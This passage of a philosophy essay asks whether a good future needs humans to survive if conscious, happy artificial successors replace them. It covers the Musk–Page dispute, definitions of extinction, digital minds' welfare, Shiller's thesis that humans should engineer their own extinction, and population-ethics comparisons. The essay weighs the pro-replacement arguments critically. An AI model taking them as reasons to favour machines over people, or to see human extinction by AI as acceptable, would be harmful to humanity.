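# Does a good future require that humans survive?

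## What the question asks

The question is whether the world would lose anything that matters if humans disappeared but other beings, probably artificial ones, lived on in their place with lives at least as good as ours. Most writing about human extinction assumes that nobody comes after us, but a smaller body of work, in moral philosophy and lately in the technology industry, considers this case. The question belongs to what the philosopher Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, calls existential ethics, the study of whether and why human extinction would be bad or wrong. The field is young. Until the nineteenth century, Torres writes, almost nobody in the West thought that humanity could die out. Most people believed in a Great Chain of Being, a complete hierarchy of creatures from which no kind could disappear, and Christian teaching predicted a different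 end for humanity.

The technology executives Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, fell out over the question at a birthday party. According to a newspaper account carried by the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), Page described a digital utopia in which humans would merge with intelligent machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk dates the exchange to 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of him places it at his party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

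Musk told the story again in court in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded and later left. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him as telling the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him that name. According to his testimony in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Musk also asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page answered that this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. We have only Musk's word for that answer, and he gave it while explaining why he had founded the company he was suing. He lost the case, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Other evidence of Page's views comes from Torres (2023), whose opinion piece *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*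 attributes to him the belief that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if people leave digital minds free.

The blogger Scott Alexander started from the same quarrel in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) and found that his answer depended on the story. In one story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to the great robots of the past and remember humans fondly, while the humans stay on Earth or gradually die out. In the other, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everybody and turns the galaxy into paperclips, leaving no conscious beings anywhere. The robot galaxy sounded basically fine to him. But even after granting the successors everything he could think to ask for, he wrote, "there's still a residual core of resistance that bothers me", which he illustrated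 with an alien fleet on its way to seize the Earth. The philosophical problem is what this resistance consists of, and whether it gives anyone a reason or is only a feeling.

### What the successors are like

This debate involves generous assumptions about the successors. They are conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be one of them. They are distinct individuals, not a single mind spread over many machines. Their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them, is at least as high as ours. They usually also have art, science and philosophy.

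None of this is a prediction, and Alexander has worries about each item. Consciousness may accompany only a few of the useful ways of processing information. Cooperating copies of one language model might resemble a hive more than a nation. Music may be a by-product of the human brain's design, and intense optimisation for a single goal could eliminate it. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, are more hopeful about consciousness. They hold that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support the view that consciousness is not essentially biological, and they think it overconfident to be nearly certain that digital minds will never have it.

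The question is harder when humanity's successors are conscious and happy, because a future of unconscious machines is too easy to reject. Torres describes a world exactly like ours in which people run experiments, write poetry and root for their favourite teams but feel nothing. Torres thinks most people who would welcome digital successors would call that world worthless, no better than if humanity had died out without successors. Torres calls such an outcome normative extinction, meaning that humans have successors but the successors lack something they ought to have. Someone who objects to a future of unconscious machines may object only to the loss of consciousness, so the objection doesn't show that humans in particular matter. If the successors are conscious and happy, any remaining objection must be about something else.

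Beings of this kind would also have moral status, meaning that their interests would count morally for their own sake. A dog has moral status, so kicking one wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a parked car, which has no moral status, wrongs at most its owner.

The assumptions specify what the successors are like, but not how the humans disappear. It matters a good deal whether the humans dwindle peacefully over centuries or die by violence.

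### Two meanings of "human extinction"

In the narrow sense, humanity is *Homo sapiens*, and it goes extinct when its last member dies. Many people who write about extinction risk mean something broader. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He did not specify a species, and he later wrote that the biological concept of a species need not match what we have reason to value. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to mean both *Homo sapiens* and "whatever descendants with at least comparable moral status we may have", including non-biological ones.

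These broad definitions disagree about some unusual cases. The paperclip machine is intelligent and comes from the Earth, so by Bostrom's phrase intelligent life has survived, although its potential has surely suffered. If the machine lacks moral status, it is not human by Greaves and MacAskill's definition. Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, extends the word "humanity" to any new moral agents that we bring about, meaning beings that can respond to moral reasons. A newborn baby has moral status but is not yet a moral agent, so a population of contented, childlike machines might count as human for Greaves and MacAskill but not for Ord. The debate assumes successors that are conscious, cultured and presumably capable of moral thought, and all the broad definitions would count their survival as humanity's survival.

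The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, takes the opposite view. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, a world in which every human life is wretched, and a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who can keep themselves alive but cannot rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* survives in each case, but she thinks humanity does not. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On that definition, humanity ends when machines take over, even if the machines can do everything humans could.

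Her definition probably fits what many people mean, but it cannot settle whether replacement would be a loss. She says herself that anybody who insists on human bodies needs to explain why the bodies matter. Two people may disagree about whether to call a world of flourishing machines extinction or survival and still agree about every fact in it, and even about how good it is.

More often, people use the same words but disagree about substance. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed. Suppose one signatory, Anna, had *Homo sapiens* in mind, while another, Ben, was using the broad sense of "human". If the last human died peacefully and conscious machines flourished long afterwards, Anna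 would say that the extinction she signed against had happened, while Ben would say that humanity was doing well. This is why Torres calls the sentence "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker says what "human" covers. Two more of Torres's terms distinguish what Anna and Ben oppose. Terminal extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears for ever, and final extinction means that it also leaves no successors, so replacement is terminal extinction without final extinction.

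Torres then accuses many notable signatories of caring little whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The accusation draws on quotations from Bostrom, Ord and others, but the broad definition of "human" alone would not support it. Defining "human" broadly changes what counts as extinction without implying anything about how bad it would be to kill eight billion people. Greaves and MacAskill adopt their definition in a footnote, while estimating how many lives the future may hold.

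### Going extinct and being extinct

"Extinction" is also ambiguous. Torres separates going extinct, the process by which the last humans disappear, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Two people may agree that it would be bad if a pandemic ended humanity, but for different reasons. One may be thinking only of the roughly eight billion people who would suffer and die, while the other is also thinking of everyone who would then never live. Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people would live if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth.

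In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was far greater, because the death of the last survivors would also prevent all future people from existing. Someone who cares only about the process of going extinct will say that the badness increases with each death and stops increasing at the last one, whereas Parfit thought the last death increased it sharply.

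Torres sorts the possible positions into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, so a replacement in which nobody suffers or dies early is no loss. On further-loss views, being extinct involves losses of its own, so whether replacement is acceptable depends on whether the successors can supply what would otherwise be missing. On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist. Those who want to free resources for better-off artificial beings, as Derek Shiller proposed in 2017, would welcome replacement, but a pessimist who thinks conscious life itself is the problem would not.

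Further-loss views divide over whether it would be bad for successors to replace humans. If an empty future is bad because it lacks happy lives, great art or scientific discovery, then successors who have all of these would make up for the loss, and Parfit's reason for dreading the last death would not apply to replacement. A further-loss theorist who still objects must name a loss that only the absence of humans could cause.

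### Value, action and attitude

People who mean the same thing by "human" and "extinction" can still disagree in at least three ways. They may disagree about value, meaning whether a future with flourishing successors and no humans is as good as one with humans. They may disagree about action, meaning whether it would be right or wrong to bring about replacement or to resist it. Or they may disagree about attitude, meaning whether humans may reasonably prefer that humans survive even if both futures are equally good. The first two correspond to Greaves and MacAskill's distinction between axiological claims, which are about how good things are, and deontic claims, which are about what we ought to do.

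Whether a future without humans would be good, whether anyone may bring it about, and whether anyone may force others to prevent it are separate questions. Suppose a doctor could painlessly kill a healthy patient and bring an equally happy person into existence. The amount of happiness in the world would stay about the same, but the killing would still be murder. So even if our successors' lives are worth exactly as much as ours, it does not follow that anyone may get rid of us. A loss of value also does not automatically justify preventing it. If everyone freely decided to have no children, a person who thought the resulting world much worse would still need a justification for forcing anyone to have them. The exchange between Page and Musk, as Musk tells it, mixed these questions. "What if AI wipes out all humans?" asks about both the killing and the world that follows, and "fine" might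 have answered only one of them.

People usually ask the question about value from an impartial standpoint, which gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. A nurse in an emergency ward is impartial when she sends in the worst-injured patient first, even though her own neighbour is also waiting. But a father has a reason to attend his daughter's school concert that the man across the street does not have, whether or not she plays better than the other children. Philosophers call such a reason agent-relative, meaning that it holds for some agents because of who they are. In this case, it holds because he is her father. Partiality means giving someone extra weight because of a relationship.

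If humans have agent-relative reasons to care about human survival, they can reasonably want it even where an impartial observer would be indifferent. With his insult, Page in effect denied that they have such reasons. Speciesism is the practice of giving weight to species membership itself, and its critics class it with racism. Its defenders see it as closer to the father's loyalty, and some accept the label.

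### How strong is "requires"?

The claim that a good future requires human survival has at least three versions, and they differ a great deal in how much they ask anyone to believe:

- No future without humans is good.
- Every future without humans is worse than it could have been.
- Human survival adds something of value to a future, but other goods can outweigh it.

Anyone who accepts the strongest version must conclude that Alexander's robot galaxy, with its politics, monuments and billions of contented citizens, is not good. Few people would say so outright, though Finneron-Burns comes close when she concludes that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct.

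The middle version allows that the robot galaxy might be wonderful, but holds that some possible future with humans would have been better still, so the best possible future always includes humans. The weakest version drops that guarantee. Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?* describes theorists whose view fits this version. They hold that our reasons to prevent extinction come partly from the welfare of future lives and partly from additional values in the existence of humanity itself. One such value is humanity's "final" value, its value for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Someone can hold that humanity has final value without saying how much.

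The middle and weakest versions both compare the value that human survival adds with the value that the successors would forgo to make room for humans. On the weakest version, a future with humans is better only when human survival adds more than the successors forgo. On the middle version, there is always some way of keeping humans that meets this condition.

The size of *c* depends partly on empirical facts. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of well over 250 million rocky planets in the habitable zones of the Milky Way. If the successors could settle them all and humans kept only the Earth, *c* would be less than one part in 250 million of what the successors could have had, assuming the planets are roughly alike. Someone who put quite a low value on human survival might still conclude that humans should stay. If both had to live off one planet, *c* could be very large, and on the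 weakest version, a future without humans might then be better.

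## The impartial case for valuing successors equally

Weighing what human survival adds against what the successors forgo makes sense only if human survival adds something. There is a simple argument that it adds nothing:

1. Welfare matters wherever it occurs, and equal amounts of it matter equally.
2. The material that makes up a mind does not matter in itself.
3. Successors could have at least as much welfare as the humans who would otherwise have lived.
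4. Membership of the human species adds no value of its own.
5. So a future of flourishing successors is at least as good as a future with humans.

The conclusion concerns only the value of such a future, not whether it would be permissible to bring it about. It also doesn't quite follow as it stands, because a future might contain valuable things besides welfare, such as an ancient city that the successors would let fall into ruin. The argument needs a further premise, either that such things are valuable only for what they do for conscious beings or that the successors' future would contain others just as good.

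### The point of view of the universe

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) gave the classic statement of the impartial standpoint in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He began with a single life, arguing that it is imprudent to give up a larger pleasure next year for a smaller one today, because the mere date of an experience is no reason to care about it more or less. A person's good on the whole is the sum of the goods of every moment. He then extended this reasoning across lives, defining universal good as the sum of the goods of all human or sentient beings. He found it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", meaning a way of judging in which it makes no difference which individual is oneself.

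He added the qualification that one individual's good may deserve more attention if there are special grounds for expecting more good in that case. So anyone who takes this impartial view cannot ignore the successors because they are strangers, and will also favour them once they can have better lives than ours.

Sidgwick thought it "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being. He also held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. If the pleasures of animals and of people not yet born count, it is hard to see why a future machine's pleasure should not count too.

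The best way to resist this argument is one that Sidgwick described. No argument can move an egoist who says only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, because nobody can prove that the difference between his happiness and another person's is not all-important for him. But if he claims that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he must explain why an equal happiness elsewhere is not equally good. People who want humanity to survive can likewise say that human survival matters enormously to them, as humans, without making any claim about how good the future is overall. That position is consistent, but it answers the attitude question and leaves the value question unanswered.

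Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, argued that the impartial standpoint separates the justification of what people do from the dispositions that make them who they are. Sidgwick, for example, held that people should mostly look after those close to them because doing so usually serves the universal good, but a mother does not love her son for that reason. The criticism makes it doubtful that anyone could live by the standpoint. It is a weaker objection to using the standpoint to compare two futures, because people can judge which is better without giving up their ordinary loves and loyalties.

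### Material and origin

Two principles support the claim that material does not matter to moral status. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take them from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination is the same claim about beings that differ only in how they came into existence. If a man learned that his wife's brain had contained artificial neurons since birth, he would have no reason to take her headaches less seriously.

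Sidgwick gave a deeper reason a century earlier. He wrote that the processes of a living body, considered purely as movements of particles, are neither good nor bad, and that if human life is desirable, it must be because of the consciousness that accompanies it. Someone who accepts that the successors are conscious but still gives weight to what they are made of has to say that one of two identical pains matters less because it occurs in silicon.

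The two principles apply only to beings with the same functionality and experience, such as a human brain and an exact digital emulation of it. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's, and the principles do not determine the moral status of a mind unlike any we know. The most promising objection is that a body like ours may be part of what makes a life go well, because people share meals, hold their children and grow old together. This objection has little to do with silicon as such. It depends on machines having less welfare, so it needs an argument about welfare.

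### How much welfare successors could have

The impartial argument requires only that successors do as well as humans. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could do far better with the same resources. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they list nine ways digital minds might qualify.

A digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. With enough hardware, a mature digital mind can also be copied at once, whereas humans take nine months to produce a baby and many years to raise it.

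Digital minds might also run thousands or even millions of times faster than brains, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. But doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice the hardware, so running minds faster gives each one much more experience without adding much to the total that the same hardware can produce.

Engineered successors might also feel more pleasure than humans can. Evolution gave humans enjoyments that fade with boredom and habit, because constant bliss would not have helped our ancestors have children. Designers could remove those limits. Evolution also favored extreme pain over extreme pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Designers might create pleasures more intense than any human has felt, which could be as strong as the worst torments.

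On other theories, welfare is getting what one wants. Designers could build minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. They might also build minds with superhumanly strong wants, though there is no agreed way to compare the strength of different individuals' wants. If welfare consists of goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might know more, keep more friends for longer and pursue harder projects without losing interest.

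The ninth reason is that human-sized minds are probably not the best use of resources. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources minds need as they get bigger, a vast number of tiny minds would be best. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be better. Human-sized minds would be best only if this relation happened to change near our own size, which would be a suspicious coincidence.

The list is persuasive because it draws on several rival theories of welfare, so digital minds would fare better than humans whichever of them is correct. But some items are weaker than others. A mind that wants only for fourteen stars to exist has everything it wants, yet few people would say that it flourishes. The example seems a better reason to doubt that welfare consists in getting what one wants than to build the mind. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'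 (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out another weakness. A super-beneficiary is defined as an individual who gets more from resources than any human does, but rapid copying would let digital minds outweigh humans as a group even if none of them were super-beneficiaries. Copying strengthens the case only if adding happy lives makes a future better, which is disputed in population ethics.

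A critic can also deny that the two kinds of welfare are comparable. On an Aristotelian view, to do well is to flourish as the kind of thing one is. There is no common scale for comparing a flourishing oak with a flourishing horse, and there might be none for comparing a flourishing machine with a flourishing human. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish in this sense too, but they admit it is unclear what flourishing to a radically superhuman degree would mean. If the comparison makes no sense, the successors' future is neither worse than ours nor "at least as good".

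### Species membership

The case against giving weight to species begins with a rule of fairness. Sidgwick held that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it is also wrong for A to treat B that way, unless a difference in their natures or circumstances gives a reasonable ground for it. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever says that species is such a ground, though it does not prove that species never is. Sidgwick did not think anyone could meet that burden by pointing to the human body. He saw nothing desirable in the existence of human organisms, even if it lasted forever, apart from the conscious life that comes with it.

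One could reply that people are entitled to favour their own kind, much as states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to excuse the oppression of other humans and the abuse of animals. Even if the comparison is unfair, a reason to favour one's own kind is not a reason to think the world is better with them in it. Anyone who thinks that species adds to the value of a future has to hold that humanity has final value.

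### Shiller's case for replacement

The argument so far has only compared futures, but Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humans should act on the comparison. Shiller assumes people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to fall in love. He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not for well-being, so he sees no reason for a designed creature to share their faults.

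The moral part of his argument starts from something most people accept. According to the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not improve our own well-being in ways that harm future generations far more than they benefit us, for instance by warming the climate for economic gain. Under the Future Beneficence Principle, we should also make fairly small sacrifices if they would make later generations much better off.

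Both principles apply even if our choice changes who will exist. Large policies do this by affecting who meets whom and when they have children. The people who suffer in a warmer climate may owe their existence to the policy that warmed it. If so, the policy has not made them worse off. Anyone who still thinks the policy wrong must accept that we can have reasons to prefer a better-off population to a different, worse-off one. The same sort of reason can then apply to a choice between human descendants and artificial ones.

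Shiller finds a parallel in procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, one with the best prospects in life. Savulescu was writing about medical choices in human reproduction, but Shiller reasons that the principle favours artificial offspring if they could have better lives than biological ones, and that being made of silicon is morally irrelevant. He relies on his own principle because it also counts all later generations, and we would have far stronger reason to create an endless utopia than one happy child.

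His conclusion, the Artificial Replacement Thesis, is that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer human extinction and devote the resources to them. In a footnote, he calls it about as plausible that we should go further and end all animal life on Earth for the same purpose, which would also end wild animal suffering.

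Shiller's thesis is milder in practice than it sounds. People could have artificial children in place of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. Shiller does not defend forcing replacement on people who object, ask anyone to commit suicide, or deny anyone the right to have natural children. He leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong, and claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing".

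### Harming the future and failing to improve it

Shiller moves from a duty not to harm to a duty to benefit because he can find no good way to separate them. One familiar way is to distinguish doing from allowing, since emptying a stranger's bank account seems worse than declining to fill it. Shiller calls this distinction highly suspect. He thinks its appeal comes from the difference between intending a bad result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles refers to intentions.

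Shiller argues that a rule against lowering future well-being would also forbid failing to raise it. Suppose average well-being in the coming centuries would be 60 if humans carry on as they are, 40 if they pollute the planet and 90 if they make way for successors. Polluting seems to lower well-being by 20, while carrying on merely fails to raise it by 30. But different individuals would live in each future, so nobody drops from 60 to 40 or rises from 60 to 90. Shiller concludes that the rule can only forbid choosing a lower level over a higher one, which means it forbids choosing 60 over 90 as well. A critic may reply that 60 is the baseline because history is already heading there. Shiller answers that when the future depends so heavily on what we choose, it is not obvious that history is heading anywhere in particular.

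This argument is too quick because Shiller declines to say why we have duties to future generations, and one plausible explanation supports only the duty not to harm them. Perhaps it is wrong to leave people below a decent minimum, such as without clean water, whether or not they would have existed otherwise. If the minimum is 50, a child born into the polluted world has a complaint. A human child born at 60 could hardly complain that she was not a machine at 90, and the machine cannot complain because it never exists.

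His second argument is that almost every large policy does some damage to the far future, so we would have to reject even very good policies if benefits could not make up for harms. This proves that benefits have some weight, but not that they have as much as harms. For example, someone who counts every harm double could still support a railway whose benefits are three times its harms.

The Future Beneficence Principle also applies only when we would sacrifice comparatively little, and Shiller measures that sacrifice mainly by how comfortable the last generations would be. But many people work on projects they expect later humans to continue. They might count the end of humanity as a great loss even if they died in comfort, and it is hard to exclude this loss without first deciding that their attachment to humanity gives them no reason to want it to survive. Shiller could answer that the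 gain to endless generations would still be much greater. His argument would then depend on the enormous size of that gain, and someone who gives less weight to benefits than to harms can resist it.

### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

One objection is that human flaws make our lives better. Achievements mean more when they are difficult, and a creature that always got what it wanted might be happy but shallow. Shiller grants that obstacles can be good. But it is very unlikely that evolution gave us exactly the right amount of misery, and we don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will value financial security later. If mortality or romantic failure improves a life, the designers of our successors can include it in whatever amount is best.

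In *After The Humans Are Gone* (2007), Dietrich argued that humans should build machines that would keep humanity's art and science without the violence he traced to evolution, and then leave the world to them. He considered the objection that machines given a complete scientific world-view would feel no awe, and so would create no art or profound science. He replied that philosophy would still amaze them because, for example, they would be conscious and, like us, unable to explain why.

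Another objection is that humans could improve themselves instead. Medicine might cure ageing, and genetics might make us kinder. Shiller thinks it will probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair human bodies, which weren't designed to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food and space, so the same resources would support fewer of them than of their successors. This reply depends on predictions about technology, and it gives little reason to replace humans if the successors have other planets to live on.

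One objection is that humans add variety to the world even if other beings live better. We protect pandas without believing that a panda's life is as good as a person's. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who mostly share one psychology, and that humans have also reduced the diversity of nature. Shiller adds that it may be unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, and that if the species must survive, a token number of humans would be enough.

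These are good answers if diversity is what people value. But most conservationists would not let the panda die out in exchange for three new species of engineered bear, even though that would increase diversity. They seem to care about pandas in particular, and people who want humanity to survive may care about humanity in the same way.

Shiller allows sceptics three replies. The first is that artificial minds are impossible, or that we could never know whether we had made one. He finds this reasonable, especially the doubt about knowledge, but it doesn't answer the moral question, and a better understanding of minds might undermine it. The second is that we owe future generations very little, which he considers an extreme view with few supporters. The third is that humans have some value that is hard to replace. Besides the candidates he has already rejected, he considers only naturalness,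 which designed creatures lack by definition, and he thinks it ad hoc to make that a chief virtue. If we assume that the successors are conscious and that the future matters, only the third reply remains.

### Replacement by whatever scores higher

Shiller accepts that readers may treat his argument as a *reductio*, a proof that one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable. The same suspicion applies to general accounts of what makes lives valuable. Each picks out some feature, such as happiness, knowledge or moral virtue. Humans are unlikely to have as much of that feature as any being could, so the account seems to recommend replacing us with beings that have more.

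In 1974, Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that gains far more from each sacrifice than others lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. A less hedonistic theory would not necessarily protect us, since digital minds could also surpass humans in friendship and moral virtue, according to Shulman and Bostrom.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) observes that an AI that cared equally about all well-being would be willing to give way to any system that produced slightly more of it. Our successors would therefore be no safer from replacement than we are, since a second generation of machines might produce more well-being than the first.

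One can reply that this counts against the account. A theory of what makes lives valuable should explain why people matter. If it implies that each person should give way to a better being, perhaps it explains only why happiness or knowledge matters, and treats people as containers for it.

The strength of this reply depends on how sure one is that humans should not make way for successors. People have rejected sound moral principles before because they disliked the consequences. The reply is also stronger against Shiller's thesis than against the claim that the successors' future would be at least as good, since one can accept that claim and deny that anyone has to act on it.

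A general account that avoids the problem is also hard to design. Hendrycks proposes that an agent should multiply each being's well-being by its connectedness to the agent, which is roughly how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, relationships and traits that being carries, and add up the results. Utilitarianism gives everyone a connectedness of one, while egoism gives one to oneself and zero to everybody else. Suppose a woman is a quarter as connected to a certain successor as she is to a human neighbour. She would let the successor take the neighbour's place only if it had more than four times the neighbour's well-being. The weighting makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out. An account that ruled it out would have to value particular people, or humanity itself, for being the ones they are, and not for a feature that something else could have more of.

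## What theories of population ethics say about replacement

A future of successors would probably contain a different number of individuals from a future of humans. The same resources might support more successors than humans, so comparing the two futures requires deciding whether extra happy lives make a future better. Population ethics addresses this question, and a population axiology is a theory that ranks populations from better to worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks what such theories imply about human survival. He judges impartially and counts every being with moral status, human or not.

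Consider three futures, each lasting one generation and using the same resources. In H, ten billion humans live at a welfare of 60, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. In S, there are no humans, and twenty billion successors live at 80, each using half the resources of a human. In M, a hundred million humans remain at 60, which leaves enough resources for 19.8 billion successors at 80. Nobody can measure welfare this precisely, but the numbers make it easy to see what counts under each theory.

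### Totals, averages and critical levels

On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. The average view divides that sum by the number of people. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount L from each person's welfare before adding, so an extra life improves a population only if its welfare is above L. If L is 20, adding a life with welfare 15 makes the world slightly worse, even though the life is good for the person who lives it.

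| Future | Total | Average | Critical-level value (L = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: 10 billion humans | 600 billion | 60 | 400 billion |
| S: 20 billion successors | 1,600 billion | 80 | 1,200 billion |
| M: 0.1 billion humans, 19.8 billion successors | 1,590 billion | 79.9 | 1,192 billion |

All three views rank S above M and M above H. Variable-value theories give the same order. The survey article *Population Ethics* describes these theories as close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones. S has more lives and a higher average than M, and M has more lives and a higher average than H.

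The ranking also doesn't depend on setting the critical level, L, at 20. In billions, S beats M by 10 − 0.1L and beats H by 1,000 − 10L, while M beats H by 990 − 9.9L. These margins stay positive until L reaches 100, which is higher than anyone's welfare in the example. A high critical level is worse for humans than a low one, because at 70, H scores −100 billion, which makes it worse than an empty world, while S still scores 200 billion.

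Some theorists replace the critical level with a range. On these views, according to *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, adding a life with welfare inside the range makes the new population incommensurable with the old one, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If one future is better than another only when it is better at every level in the range, S still ranks first for any range below 100.

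On the average view, the population includes people who have already lived. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far at an average of 30. Adding H raises the average across all of history to 32.7, adding M raises it to 38.28, and adding S to 38.33. According to *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), a wide range of non-additive theories agree with some additive theory once the population that our choices cannot affect is large enough. For example, if N individuals already exist at average b, adding n more at average a raises the overall average by n(a − b)/(N + n). When N is very large compared with n, the denominator hardly varies between options, so the ranking depends on n(a − b), as it does on a critical-level view with the level at b.

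The theories agree about S because its inhabitants are both more numerous and better off. They disagree when only one of these is true. Two thousand billion tiny minds, each with a welfare of 1, would have a total of 2,000 billion, so on the total view it would be better to replace the flourishing successors of S with them. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view avoids it, but implies that a single successor at 81 is better than twenty billion at 80. Owen Clifton, in a paper whose abstract Queen's University published, objects that a dystopia may contain a greater net sum of happiness than a utopia. Anyone who welcomes successors because of their total welfare should therefore ask what the individual lives are like.

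The total view also gives human survival no value in itself. Sidgwick, who held this view, said that ending humanity would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" (quoted in Beard and Kaczmarek 2019, *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*). On the total view, however, ending humanity would not be wrong if happier successors followed, and refusing to create them would be. Finneron-Burns discusses the related objection that if extinction is bad only because it prevents happy lives, trillions of people living all at once would be just as good as the same number spread over a much longer period.

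### Extra weight for human lives

None of these formulas has a term for species. If the humans had been at 80 and the successors at 60, with their resources also swapped, every theory would have favoured the humans by the same margin.

One could give human welfare extra weight. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, so that a mouse's pain matters less than a human's equally intense pain. Mogensen sets such differences aside for simplicity. They would favor humans only if humans had the higher status, and a theory that ranks beings by their mental capacities might well rank the successors higher. To be sure of favoring humans, the weight would have to depend on being human.

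Suppose each unit of human welfare counts w times as much as a successor's. A human uses the resources of two successors, who would have had 160 units between them, so humans are the better use of resources only if 60w is more than 160, or w is more than about 2.67. S is best if w is below that figure and H is best if w is above it, with M second either way. Weighting each human life therefore favours either no humans or as many as possible, which is an odd result for somebody who mainly wants humanity to survive. Such a person seems to value the existence of humans, but not in steady proportion to their number. A fixed value for human survival, which the philosopher Johann Frick's idea of humanity's final value might support, would put M first if it were worth more than the 10 billion units by which S exceeds M.

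### People who already exist

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Jan Narveson applied this idea to future generations in his 1967 article "Utilitarianism and New Generations". He argued that utilitarians should want people to be happy, but that this gives nobody a duty to create more people to increase happiness. The usual slogan is that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Narveson accepted that on this view people have no obligation to keep humanity going.

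On a person-affecting view, if nobody in H or S exists yet, neither future is worse for anyone, so the difference of 1,000 billion units gives no reason to choose S. Only the effects on people alive now matter on this view. A violent replacement would therefore be wrong because it would deprive them of decades of life, but there would be little or nothing wrong with a last generation that freely has no children and grows old in comfort. The view still doesn't support Shiller's call to make way for better-off beings, since beings who never come to exist are not worse off for it.

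This view faces the non-identity problem, which arose in Shiller's climate example. The people who live with the bad results of a policy may owe their existence to it, so it has not made them worse off. A person-affecting theorist who still wants to call the policy bad has to weigh their lives against the better lives that different people would have had without it. But then it is hard to explain why we may not also compare a human life at welfare level 60 with a successor's life at 80.

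Many who share Narveson's view about happy lives still think it bad to create miserable ones. This combination, called the procreation asymmetry, complicates the case for successors. Suppose one life in a thousand is miserable among humans and successors alike. S then contains twenty million miserable lives and H ten million. Since the happy lives in both add no value, H is better than S, and an empty world is better than either. So the asymmetry can count against replacement, but only for a reason that also counts against human survival. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) defends the asymmetry against two arguments by Jeff McMahan and concludes that neither quite discredits it.

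### The contractualist account

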